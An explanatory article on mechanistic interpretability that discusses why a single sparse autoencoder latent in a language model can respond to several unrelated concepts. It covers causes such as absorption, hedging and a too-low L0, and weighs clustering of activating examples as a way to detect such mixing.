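# Detecting Mixed Meanings Within a Single Sparse Autoencoder Latent

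## What does it mean for one latent to have more than one meaning?

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents every token by an activation vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Some latents seem to have a single meaning when someone inspects a few examples, but respond to two or more unrelated things.

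### Superposition

Neurons, the individual entries in the activation vectors of certain layers, are poor units to inspect because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

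The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with *d* neurons has *d* dimensions, but the model may benefit from representing many more than *d* features, or properties of the input worth tracking. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. At most *d* directions can be perpendicular to one another, so beyond that number the features interfere, and the presence of one slightly shifts the readings for some others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Rarity helps because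 two rare features seldom appear together, so their overlap rarely does any damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length theory of deep learning, adds that the network must also tolerate some interference, which makes rare features natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of neurons in language models, distinguishes mixed meaning from superposition by scale. Studying a single neuron can show that it has several meanings, but showing superposition requires finding more features in the layer than it has neurons. Superposition guarantees that some neurons are mixed, but neurons can also be mixed without it. If a layer held exactly as many features as neurons, but the feature directions were tilted away from the neuron axes, each neuron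 would respond to several features.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and only a few are present on any token, then a method that looks for a few directions adding up to each activation vector might recover them. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Write **x** for the activation vector. The encoder gives each latent *i* an activation

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + b_i\big)$$

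where **w**ᵢ is a list of weights belonging to that latent, **b**_d is an offset that all latents share, *b*ᵢ is the latent's own offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number by zero. The latent therefore stays at zero unless **x** lies far enough along **w**ᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, the fixed vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. A separate encoder vector determines when the latent activates.

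Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents on every token. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that the network could escape the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Training prevents this by fixing the length of the directions. A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only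 the *k* largest activations on each token.

The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused mostly on one with 4,096 latents.

The two terms of the loss together reward accurate reconstruction from few latents. Neither term measures meaning, so expecting each latent to stand for one concept is an extra assumption. Minegishi and colleagues describe the usual scores, reconstruction error and sparsity, as a substitute for the original goal.

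### How a latent gets its label

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels, so to find out what one responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, records the tokens on which the latent's activation is above zero (its activating examples), and reads the strongest of them. Bricken and colleagues identified an Arabic-script latent this way, then checked that interpretation across the latent's full range of activations. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

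Nobody can read examples by hand for a hundred thousand latents, so language models now do most of this work. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the standard procedure. An explainer model reads a small set of high-activation examples and writes a short description, called the label. A judge model then uses the label to predict how the latent will behave on new text. The label gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

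A label based only on the strongest examples can miss other meanings. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In the smallest model, they found a neuron that responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". When they collected its strongest examples from 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 showed the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have labeled the neuron as responding to German.

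The scoring half fails in another way. Zhang and Wang give the example of a hypothetical latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. If the fresh text is a random sample, it probably contains neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the judge correctly predicts "inactive" every time.

### Monosemantic, mixed and faceted

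Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. The same definitions apply to latents, so a monosemantic latent responds to one coherent concept, and a mixed (or polysemantic) latent responds to two or more concepts with no shared meaning.

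A unit is polysemantic only if the things it activates for are unrelated. Grouping the texts that activate a unit by similarity can produce several groups, but Gurnee and colleagues note that these may or may not belong together. They call a neuron faceted if its groups share a subject, as when it activates for knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. A neuron that activates for dice and for poetry is polysemantic because the two have no common subject. Gurnee and colleagues took the term "faceted" from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), which generated separate synthetic pictures for each kind of image that a single unit in an image classifier detects, including ten for the bell-pepper unit.

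Gurnee and colleagues concede that the distinction is subjective, since nobody has formally defined what it means for two groups to share a meaning. Later scores tend to rely on an outside source to judge this. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), several measures need external concept labels. Another, the MonoSemanticity score, runs the images that activate a latent through a separate encoder network and averages how close together their representations are. Shared meaning is then defined as closeness according to that encoder, but someone still has to decide how close is close enough.

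### Five latents that look the same

In an invented example, a viewer shows seven texts that activate latent 812 of a language model's sparse autoencoder, but not how strongly each one activates it. Five describe sailors hauling a mooring line tight, and two describe a surgeon drawing a stitch closed. The explainer labels the latent "sailing". At least five different kinds of latent could have produced these examples and this label.

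Latent 812 may be mixed, responding to two subjects, sailing and surgery. If so, the rope and the thread are a coincidence, and the latent should also activate on sailing text with no rope and surgical text with no thread.

The latent may instead respond to one broad concept, such as fastening things with cord or thread. In that case, the seven sampled examples just happened to involve boats and wounds, and shoelaces, tents and bandages should also activate the latent. Nguyen and colleagues found such a case in an image network. The picture they synthesised for one unit looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, but the unit responded to anything underwater, including whales and sharks.

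A latent's single concept may also come in facets. For example, a latent that responds to fastening with cord may have examples that fall into a few separate clumps (mooring lines, surgical stitches, parcel string) with little in between. Broad and faceted latents differ in degree, and neither is mixed. However, a procedure that only counts clumps can't distinguish this faceted latent from one with three unrelated meanings, because it would find three clumps in both.

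The fourth possibility is noise, where the latent responds to sailing and activates only faintly on the two surgical sentences. The missing activation strengths would have helped here. In the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, only 25% of the tokens at the faintest activations were Arabic script, against 98% above an activation of 5. But a real second meaning could also appear at low activations, so faintness alone doesn't show that the surgical sentences are noise. Drawing many weak examples at random would help distinguish the two. Surgery is probably a second meaning if it keeps appearing, and probably noise if the next hundred examples are recipes, football reports and legal notices.

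Finally, the latent may have one narrow concept that the label gets wrong. For example, it may respond to anything being pulled tight, but the explainer named the setting instead of the act. Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons of this kind. Some that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport responded to that sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which was better described as Canadian. Another looked like an almost perfect detector of scientific paper titles, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a test that balanced false alarms against misses, but such titles made up less than half of its activations and the rest were section titles.

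A latent can also seem to have a second meaning because its label is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The latent for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". These look like a second meaning if the label is "begins with *b*", but they fit the more accurate label "*b* near the start".

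Four new sentences would separate most of the possibilities for latent 812. The table gives the activation that each version predicts.

| What latent 812 responds to | Sailors watch the tide | A surgeon asks for more anaesthetic | A parcel, loosely tied with string | A mechanic tightens a bolt | A few hundred examples, sorted by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing, and also surgery (mixed) | strong | strong | none | none | two clumps with nothing in common |
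| Fastening with cord (broad) | none | none | strong | none | an even spread over many settings |
| Fastening with cord (faceted) | none | none | strong | none | a few clumps that one description covers |
| Sailing, plus weak noise | strong | none or faint | none or faint | none or faint | one clump and a faint scatter |
| Pulling something tight (wrong label) | none | none | none | strong | many settings, always the same act |

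The new sentences can't distinguish the broad latent from the faceted one, so that distinction requires the larger sample. A real latent can also be several of these at once, for instance mixed, noisy and badly labelled.

Passing such tests does not prove that a latent has one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that activates on French text and seemed monosemantic to them, but they called this extremely difficult to prove. A proof would require defining what counts as French, since the neuron also fires on French names in English text, and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. Random samples and averages will miss a second feature if it is rare enough, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the strongest examples from text that is not expected to contain much French. A unit that looks mixed may also turn out to have one meaning, as the turtle-and-diver unit did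 when someone thought of "underwater".

### The verdict depends on the list of concepts

Whether latent 812 has one meaning depends partly on the list of concepts it is compared with. The cord-fastening version partly matches two entries in a list of subjects such as sailing, surgery and cookery, but it matches a single entry in a list that includes "fastening with cord".

Zhang and Wang build this dependence into their definition, which applies only to a set of concepts fixed beforehand at a stated level of detail. It requires a mapping from concepts to units (the latents, in an autoencoder) in which no two concepts share a unit, so that an active unit leaves no doubt about which concept is responsible. The level of detail interacts with the size of the dictionary. If a layer holds some ideal number of concepts, a dictionary with fewer latents must either leave some concepts out or make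 some latents cover several. A dictionary with more will contain latents that never activate, or several latents for the same concept. Enlarging a dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Whether the original latent was mixed or merely general again depends on the list of concepts.

With synthetic data, where the experimenter wrote the list, the condition is directly checkable. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a formula for this setting. They treat mixed meaning as a relation between the dictionary and a reference set of true concept directions **v**₁, **v**₂ and so on, and never as a property of the autoencoder alone. Each latent contributes

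$$1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)$$

and the score of the dictionary is the average over its latents. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, so a latent that lies exactly along one concept contributes 0.

Suppose the concept directions are perpendicular. If latent 812's decoder direction is an equal blend of sailing and surgery, its largest squared cosine with any concept is 1/2 and it contributes 0.5. In the harmless faceted version, the direction is an equal blend of mooring lines, stitches and parcel string. If the reference set lists those three separately, the largest squared cosine is 1/3 and the latent contributes 0.67, which is worse than the truly mixed version. If a single concept pointing along their sum replaces the three entries, the contribution falls to 0. The formula has no term for how related the concepts are, so the choice of reference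 set determines which latents count as mixed.

The same thing happens with real data when people supply the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses matching latents to human annotations, with the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" as one example. If each attribute can be matched to only one latent and all three match the same one, that latent looks mixed. But if each attribute can be matched to several latents, the shared latent can just mean "yellow", with other latents representing the head, the crown and the throat.

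Zhang, Lin and colleagues take the idea furthest by defining a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a latent therefore form a concept, even if people have no word for it, and a latent is mixed only relative to a human vocabulary. The paper cites Nick Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that the cat-and-car neuron of Inception v1 detects a single shape that cat faces and car fronts share. On the paper's account, the neuron can be described as detecting two things or one without contradiction, because the two descriptions use different lists of concepts.

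If any set of inputs may count as a concept, then "dice or poetry" is a concept and no latent is ever mixed. Calling a latent "mixed" is therefore informative only if the list of concepts is chosen before the latent is examined. If someone later proposes a shared description for the latent's inputs, such as "underwater", it should be accepted only if it predicts how the latent responds to examples that nobody has looked at yet.

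Nobody has the full list of concepts for a real language model. Zhang and Wang therefore treat a label's score as evidence about their condition, and they say this evidence depends on the level of detail chosen, the test text, the model that writes the label and the model that judges it. The judge may produce noisy or muddled descriptions. Zhang and Wang think one could in principle recover a true list of concepts for a real model, but only if the dictionary's size were close to the real number of concepts and its latents were at a level of detail that people can verify. Both requirements are hard to certify for any given autoencoder.

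### Words with several senses

A mixed latent is different from an ambiguous word, but the terms for the two are easy to confuse. Minegishi and colleagues use "polysemous" and "monosemous" for words with several senses or one, and "polysemantic" and "monosemantic" for units inside a model. The word "space" is polysemous because it can mean the place where astronauts walk or a gap between someone's teeth, and this would be true even if neural networks did not exist. The Socrates-and-Los-Angeles latent is polysemantic, although no ambiguous word is involved.

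Ambiguous words make a convenient test. Minegishi and colleagues collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense in both and half with different senses. They ran the pairs through GPT-2 small and checked which latent was most active on the shared word. Ideally, this is the same latent in both sentences when the word has the same sense, and a different one when the sense changes.

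A latent that is the most active one for both kinds of "space" fails this test, and it is mixed when judged against a list of word senses. But it might represent the written word "space", which is a single concept on a list of vocabulary items. The model has to start from the written word and seems to work out the sense gradually, since Minegishi and colleagues found that latents from deeper layers generally distinguished the senses better than latents from early layers.

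## Why does training leave several meanings in one latent?

The training loss doesn't measure whether a latent has a single meaning, so a latent with several meanings can achieve a lower loss than a latent with one. Whether it does depends mainly on the angle between the concepts' directions, how often the concepts occur on the same token, how many latents the dictionary has, and how many can be active at once.

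### Two concepts, one latent

Suppose a dictionary has one latent to spare for two concepts, whose directions **u** and **v** have length 1 and cosine *c*. The two are equally common and never occur on the same token. If the latent's decoder direction is **d**, also of length 1, its best reconstruction of **u** recovers (**u** · **d**)² of the squared length of **u**. With all offsets at zero, the latent captures this share of the variance:

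$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d})^2 + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d})^2\big]$$

A latent that points along **u** captures (1 + *c*²)/2. A latent halfway between the two concept directions has a squared cosine of (1 + *c*)/2 with each, so it captures (1 + *c*)/2. At *c* = 0.8, the halfway latent captures 0.90 and the latent along **u** captures 0.82. At *c* = 0, both capture 0.50.

Reconstruction therefore favours merging concepts with similar directions, but neither favours nor discourages merging perpendicular ones. The sparsity penalty discourages merging perpendicular concepts (*c* = 0), because the aligned latent activates at strength 1 on half of these tokens, for an average of 0.50, while the halfway latent activates at 0.71 on all of them.

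If the model gives related concepts similar directions, this kind of merging produces broad or faceted latents, such as one for knives and forks. But superposition also leaves small overlaps between unrelated concepts. At *c* = 0.1, the halfway latent captures 0.55 against 0.505, and a penalty weight λ of 0.25 is enough to cancel this small advantage.

### Concepts that share a token

Now suppose that **u** and **v** are perpendicular but always occur together. For example, every football report in the training text might be in Portuguese, and all the Portuguese text might be football reports. Each token in these reports then has the activation vector **u** + **v**, of length √2.

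Suppose **u** and **v** are orthogonal unit vectors. Two clean latents, one along each, reconstruct **u** + **v** with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent along **u** + **v** reconstructs it with an activation of √2. With the merged latent, fewer latents are active and the total activation is lower, with no added error.

This calculation works for any two concepts, however unrelated. The resulting latent looks clean because every training example that activates it is both Portuguese and about football. The second meaning becomes visible only on new text. For example, a Portuguese recipe would activate the latent at about 0.71, half its usual strength, if the encoder points the same way as the decoder and has no offset.

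### Absorption

Few concepts always occur together, but one often implies another. For example, every "short" token starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that training exploits this kind of hierarchy even when the dictionary has a latent for every concept.

In a clean dictionary with perpendicular directions for "starts with S" (the parent) and "short" (the child), the token "short" activates both latents, for a total activation of 2. If the decoder direction of the "short" latent tilts towards "starts with S", it supplies part of the spelling information, and the parent latent can activate less on that token. Once the tilt is complete, the "short" latent reconstructs the token alone with an activation of 1.41, and the parent latent does not activate. The tilt causes no error elsewhere because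 "short" never occurs without its first letter. On all other S words, the parent latent works as before.

Chanin and colleagues proved that in such a hierarchy reconstruction can stay perfect as absorption goes from none to full, while the loss falls. They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on synthetic data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, training recovered all four. When one concept (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two concepts' directions. The other two latents still represented one concept each.

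The same thing happens in Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. In one with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of spelling information. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the spelling component from latent 1085, switching it off had little effect.

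Absorption therefore leaves the parent latent with unexplained gaps and the child latent with a mixed decoder direction. The child's activating examples still seem to share a single meaning because they all contain the same word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They used a single task, naming first letters. Their measure counts only cases where one latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates the rate.

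Treating absorption as a child nested inside a parent may also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues examined a Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 latents and found 682 tokens starting with S on which its S latent did not activate. A latent for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them, but it also responded to "estanding". Across the first-letter data, half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents did not start with the relevant letter. In Top-K autoencoders, the parent latent usually had a positive score on the missed tokens, but other latents scored higher and took the available places, so absorption there looks more like competition between overlapping latents.

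### Hedging in a dictionary that is too small

Absorption happens when both concepts have latents. If only one does, the other can leak into that latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two perpendicular concepts, A and B, where A was more common.

When the concepts were independent, the latent represented A alone. The shared offset, which the decoder adds on every token, accounted for the average amount of B.

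In an experiment where B occurred only with A, on 20% of A's tokens, the trained latent's component of B was about a quarter as large as its component of A. This is close to the ratio that captures the most variance. A latent pointing only at A captures 83% of the squared length of these tokens, and adding a component of B about 0.24 times as large as the component of A raises this to 87%, the highest value possible. Increasing the sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because B never occurs without A and so never makes the latent activate on additional tokens.

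When B could occur without A but was more likely with it, the latent included B under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When B was less likely with A, the latent included a negative amount of B. The offset already adds an average amount of B to every reconstruction, so subtracting some of it when A is present reduces the error. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continued training. They ran the same extra training without the new latents as a control. If an old latent had also been representing a concept that had no latent of its own, its decoder direction should shift along the directions of the new latents. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected from random directions.

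Dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer shifted the most. The shift shrank as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly appears in links to stylesheets. The measure shows that hedging occurs, but it doesn't give the fraction of latents that are mixed enough to mislead someone.

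Enlarging the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside a large one, reduce absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in the small inner dictionaries.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can also be large enough but have too few latents active at once. The average number of active latents per token is called L0. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, where lower values give simpler descriptions but worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of concepts present.

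One experiment used synthetic data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, training recovered every concept. At 1.8, the latents for the other four all acquired a component of the correlated one, even though training started from the correct dictionary. With negative correlations, the components were negative. In a language model, the latent for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter component, because the two subjects rarely occur together.

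A larger experiment had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary was mixed throughout, but its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, small changes towards mixing always reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The common practice of comparing autoencoders by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would then favour the mixed one. At an L0 of 18, some latents were still mixed, but many others stayed correct.

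Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on indirect signs. If many latents contain pieces of the same concepts, their decoder directions should overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap was lowest at the correct L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also performed best near that value on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

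The value of 200 is less certain than the general result. On Gemma, the overlap changed little over a wide range of higher values. In the absorption study, which used different autoencoders and a different task, the cleanest first-letter latents came from Gemma Scope autoencoders with an L0 between about 25 and 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. If so, no single L0 would make every latent clean.

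### Concepts that one latent cannot isolate

Some mixing may come from the shape of the latent's active region. A latent with a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all of the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, any such latent that is active on all of its examples must also be active on some examples of the surrounding concepts.

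In an example with clusters of points in two dimensions, the best single ReLU latent for a cluster surrounded by others scored 0.405 out of 1 on a measure that balances false alarms against misses. Requiring seven latents to be active together raised the score to 0.887. Each of the seven responded to several clusters, but each excluded different neighbours.

A concept is easy to surround in two dimensions, but real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands, so this cause may be less common in language models. Poor training can also produce the same pattern. In one autoencoder, a cluster that a single latent could isolate perfectly scored 0.475 with one latent and 0.996 with three. Top-K latents are less restricted, because competition with other latents can give their active regions more complicated shapes. Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 real concepts (ten image classes and five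 review ratings), and a single Top-K latent gave the best score for 12 of them.

### How much mixing is optimal?

In hedging, absorption and low L0, a mixed dictionary has a lower training loss than a clean one. Mencattini and colleagues describe these cases in a common framework with three quantities. The rate is the average number of active latents, the distortion is the reconstruction error, and polysemanticity is the cosine-based score from the previous section.

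For a given limit on distortion, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the minimum rate. This holds for any data and follows almost directly from the definition, since a stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from. The minimum rate may also stay the same, so the result doesn't show that monosemantic latents require a higher rate.

To find out when the cost is positive, Mencattini and colleagues use a simplified model in which concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, there are no offsets, and a latent contains each concept either fully or not at all. The error on a token is then the number of concepts that the reconstruction misses or wrongly adds. In a clean dictionary, each occurrence of a concept adds either one active latent or one unit of error, so rate plus distortion always equals the average number of concepts per token. A merged latent can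 lower this sum because it reconstructs two concepts with one active latent.

Suppose a dictionary has two latents, which can both be active at once, to represent three concepts. Football and Portuguese occur together on 4% of tokens, football occurs without Portuguese on 3%, and Portuguese occurs without football on 1%. The third concept is more common than either. The best clean dictionary represents football and the third concept, so it misses Portuguese on 5% of tokens. A merged dictionary instead combines football and Portuguese in one latent that activates only when both are present. It makes an error on the 4% of tokens where just one of them occurs, so it has the lower error rate. If the two instead occur together on 3% of tokens and football occurs without Portuguese on 4%, the clean dictionary has the lower error rate, at 4% compared with 5% for the merged one.

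In general, this merger beats the clean dictionary when

$$P(\text{football and Portuguese}) > P(\text{football without Portuguese})$$

which means that more than half of the football tokens must be Portuguese. The best amount of mixing jumps from none to complete at that point, because latents in this model cannot contain a fraction of a concept. The hedging experiments allowed fractions, and there a concept that accompanied the main one only 20% of the time still leaked into its latent.

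Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence drives mixing, and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. They give one example where uncorrelated concepts merge and another where strongly correlated concepts do not. The second case seems more relevant to language models. Portuguese might be a hundred times more likely than usual in football reports and still appear in only a fifth of them. For independent concepts to merge under the inequality above, Portuguese would have to appear on more than half of *all* tokens, which is far from sparse. The simplified model's lack of an offset probably matters too. In the hedging experiment with independent concepts, the offset absorbed the average amount of the second concept and kept it out of the latent.

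Simulations with 20 synthetic concepts showed the predicted tradeoff, in which cleaner dictionaries needed more active latents or had more error. A separate test on real autoencoders for Gemma examined existing interpretability scores, not whether co-occurrence causes mixing. Its premise was that if one autoencoder has both a lower rate and a lower error than another, a faithful score should rate it as no less mixed. The test measured how often nine scores from SAEBench, a public benchmark, violated this order, with 50% expected by chance.

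For Top-K autoencoders, the score based on labels written and judged by language models violated the order in 89% of pairs. Only three scores did better than chance and had a positive overall trend, though none of the trends was strong. These scores were the accuracy of small sets of latents as classifiers (35% violations), a measure of feature splitting (44%) and a measure of absorption (48%, barely better than chance).

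This is weak evidence against the label-based score. The theory describes the best possible dictionary at each rate and error, and a trained autoencoder may fall well short of that. One that is worse on both rate and error may just be a poor autoencoder whose latents are no cleaner. Mencattini and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary for a valid score, but not enough to validate one.

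### What each cause should look like

These causes leave different traces, and several leave none in a latent's strongest examples.

| Cause | Activating examples | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few latents for concepts with similar directions | Neighbouring concepts on separate tokens, at similar strengths | One description often covers them all |
| Concepts that nearly always share a token | One group, with both concepts in every example | New text with only one of the concepts gives a weaker activation |
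| Absorption | Child latent: one narrow concept. Parent latent: a broad concept with odd gaps | The child's decoder direction overlaps with the parent's |
| Hedging | One main concept, stronger or weaker when a correlated concept is also present | The decoder direction shifts when training continues with extra latents |
| L0 too low | One main concept, plus faint activations on assorted text | Decoder directions across the dictionary overlap more than at a higher L0 |
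| A concept surrounded by others | The concept and several of its neighbours | Requiring other latents to be active as well isolates the concept |

When shared tokens or absorption cause the mixing, sorting a latent's examples by subject may not reveal it, because the mixing is in the decoder direction. An investigator would have to write new text that separates the concepts, or compare the latent's decoder direction with those of other latents. Hedging and a low L0 tilt a latent slightly away from its main concept, so their effects should be easiest to see in its weak activations.

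None of these causes strongly predicts a latent that responds equally to two unrelated concepts that never occur together, such as Socrates and Los Angeles. If the two concepts' directions are perpendicular, merging them doesn't improve reconstruction and increases the sparsity penalty. An investigator who finds such a latent should therefore check whether the model gives the concepts similar directions, which could point to a shared property that the label misses. Otherwise, the latent's flat boundary may happen to include both concepts, or training may have settled on a poor solution.

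## Can clustering a latent's activating examples show that it is mixed?

Clustering can suggest that a latent is mixed, but it can't show this alone. Sorting a latent's activating examples into groups may reveal a subject that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show whether the groups are separate meanings, facets of one meaning, or accidents of the text that the investigator used. Researchers also developed most of these methods on neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed method, which worked much less well on latents.

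### The procedure

Suppose an investigator doubts the label "sailing" on latent 812, the invented latent whose examples included mooring lines and surgical stitches. She chooses a corpus, a large body of text, and runs it through the model and the autoencoder. She samples examples from the places where the latent is active and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar examples get similar lists. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings that lie close together. A person or a language model then reads the examples in each group and writes a label for it. The investigator decides whether the labels have a meaning in common.

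Whether she finds one group about boats and another about surgical operations depends on every earlier step. With a corpus that had no medical text, she would have found only the boat group, and the same might have happened if she had sampled only the strongest examples. An embedding that captures the subject of a text would separate boats from operations even if the latent responded to a cord pulled tight in both. The algorithm would also have returned five groups if she had asked for five.

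### What counts as similar?

The simplest way to represent each excerpt for clustering is a text embedding, computed from its words by a separate network. These embeddings tend to place texts on the same subject close together, roughly as a human reader would sort them. But the separate network has no access to the latent. If the latent responds to a single word in a long recipe, the excerpt is still embedded as a recipe.

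The investigator can instead use the model's own activation vector **x**, which is the autoencoder's input. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, an early study of neurons in the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron, they collected the 100 images that activated it most and represented each image by the activations of all 2,048 channels in the same layer, averaged over the image. They grouped the images by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image as its own group and keeps merging the closest two, and stopped when the remaining groups were further apart than a fixed threshold. They then regrouped the images with k-means, removed outliers, and dropped any group with fewer than five images.

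Neuron 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes, and to three images with a net-like pattern. The procedure dropped the net images because their group was below the minimum size, and it kept 52 of the 100 images overall. In a test covering the first eight neurons, eight participants picked the odd image out of each set without a mistake. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but groups that show different facets of a single concept could pass the same test.

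The activation vector contains everything the model represents about the input at that layer, and much of it may have no effect on the unit under study. Foote (2024) proposed a remedy in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*. The neuron embedding multiplies the activation vector, entry by entry, by the unit's input weights:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{w}_i$$

The entries of **e**ᵢ add up to **w**ᵢ · **x**, the unit's activation before any offset or ReLU, so the embedding shows which coordinates the activation came from.

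For example, take a latent with weights (1, 1, 0) in a model with three coordinates. A sailing sentence has the activation vector (2, 0, 3) and a surgical sentence has (0, 2, 3). The third coordinate is 3 in both because both sentences come from news reports. Each sentence activates the latent at 2. The cosine between the two vectors is 9/13, or 0.69, so they look similar. Multiplying each coordinate by the latent's weight gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a cosine of 0, and a clustering algorithm would separate them. Weighting can also bring examples together. The vectors (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3) have a cosine of −0.38, but their weighted versions are identical.

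Foote applied this method to every neuron in GPT-2 small. He ran 10,000 web texts through the model and kept, for each neuron, the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. Agglomerative clustering then merged groups until they were more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance. Weighting the vectors reduced the typical distance within a group from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the typical distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. These figures show that the groups are tighter, but not that they match real meanings. Foote also had the impression that the groups contain fewer errors, though he describes this evidence as anecdotal.

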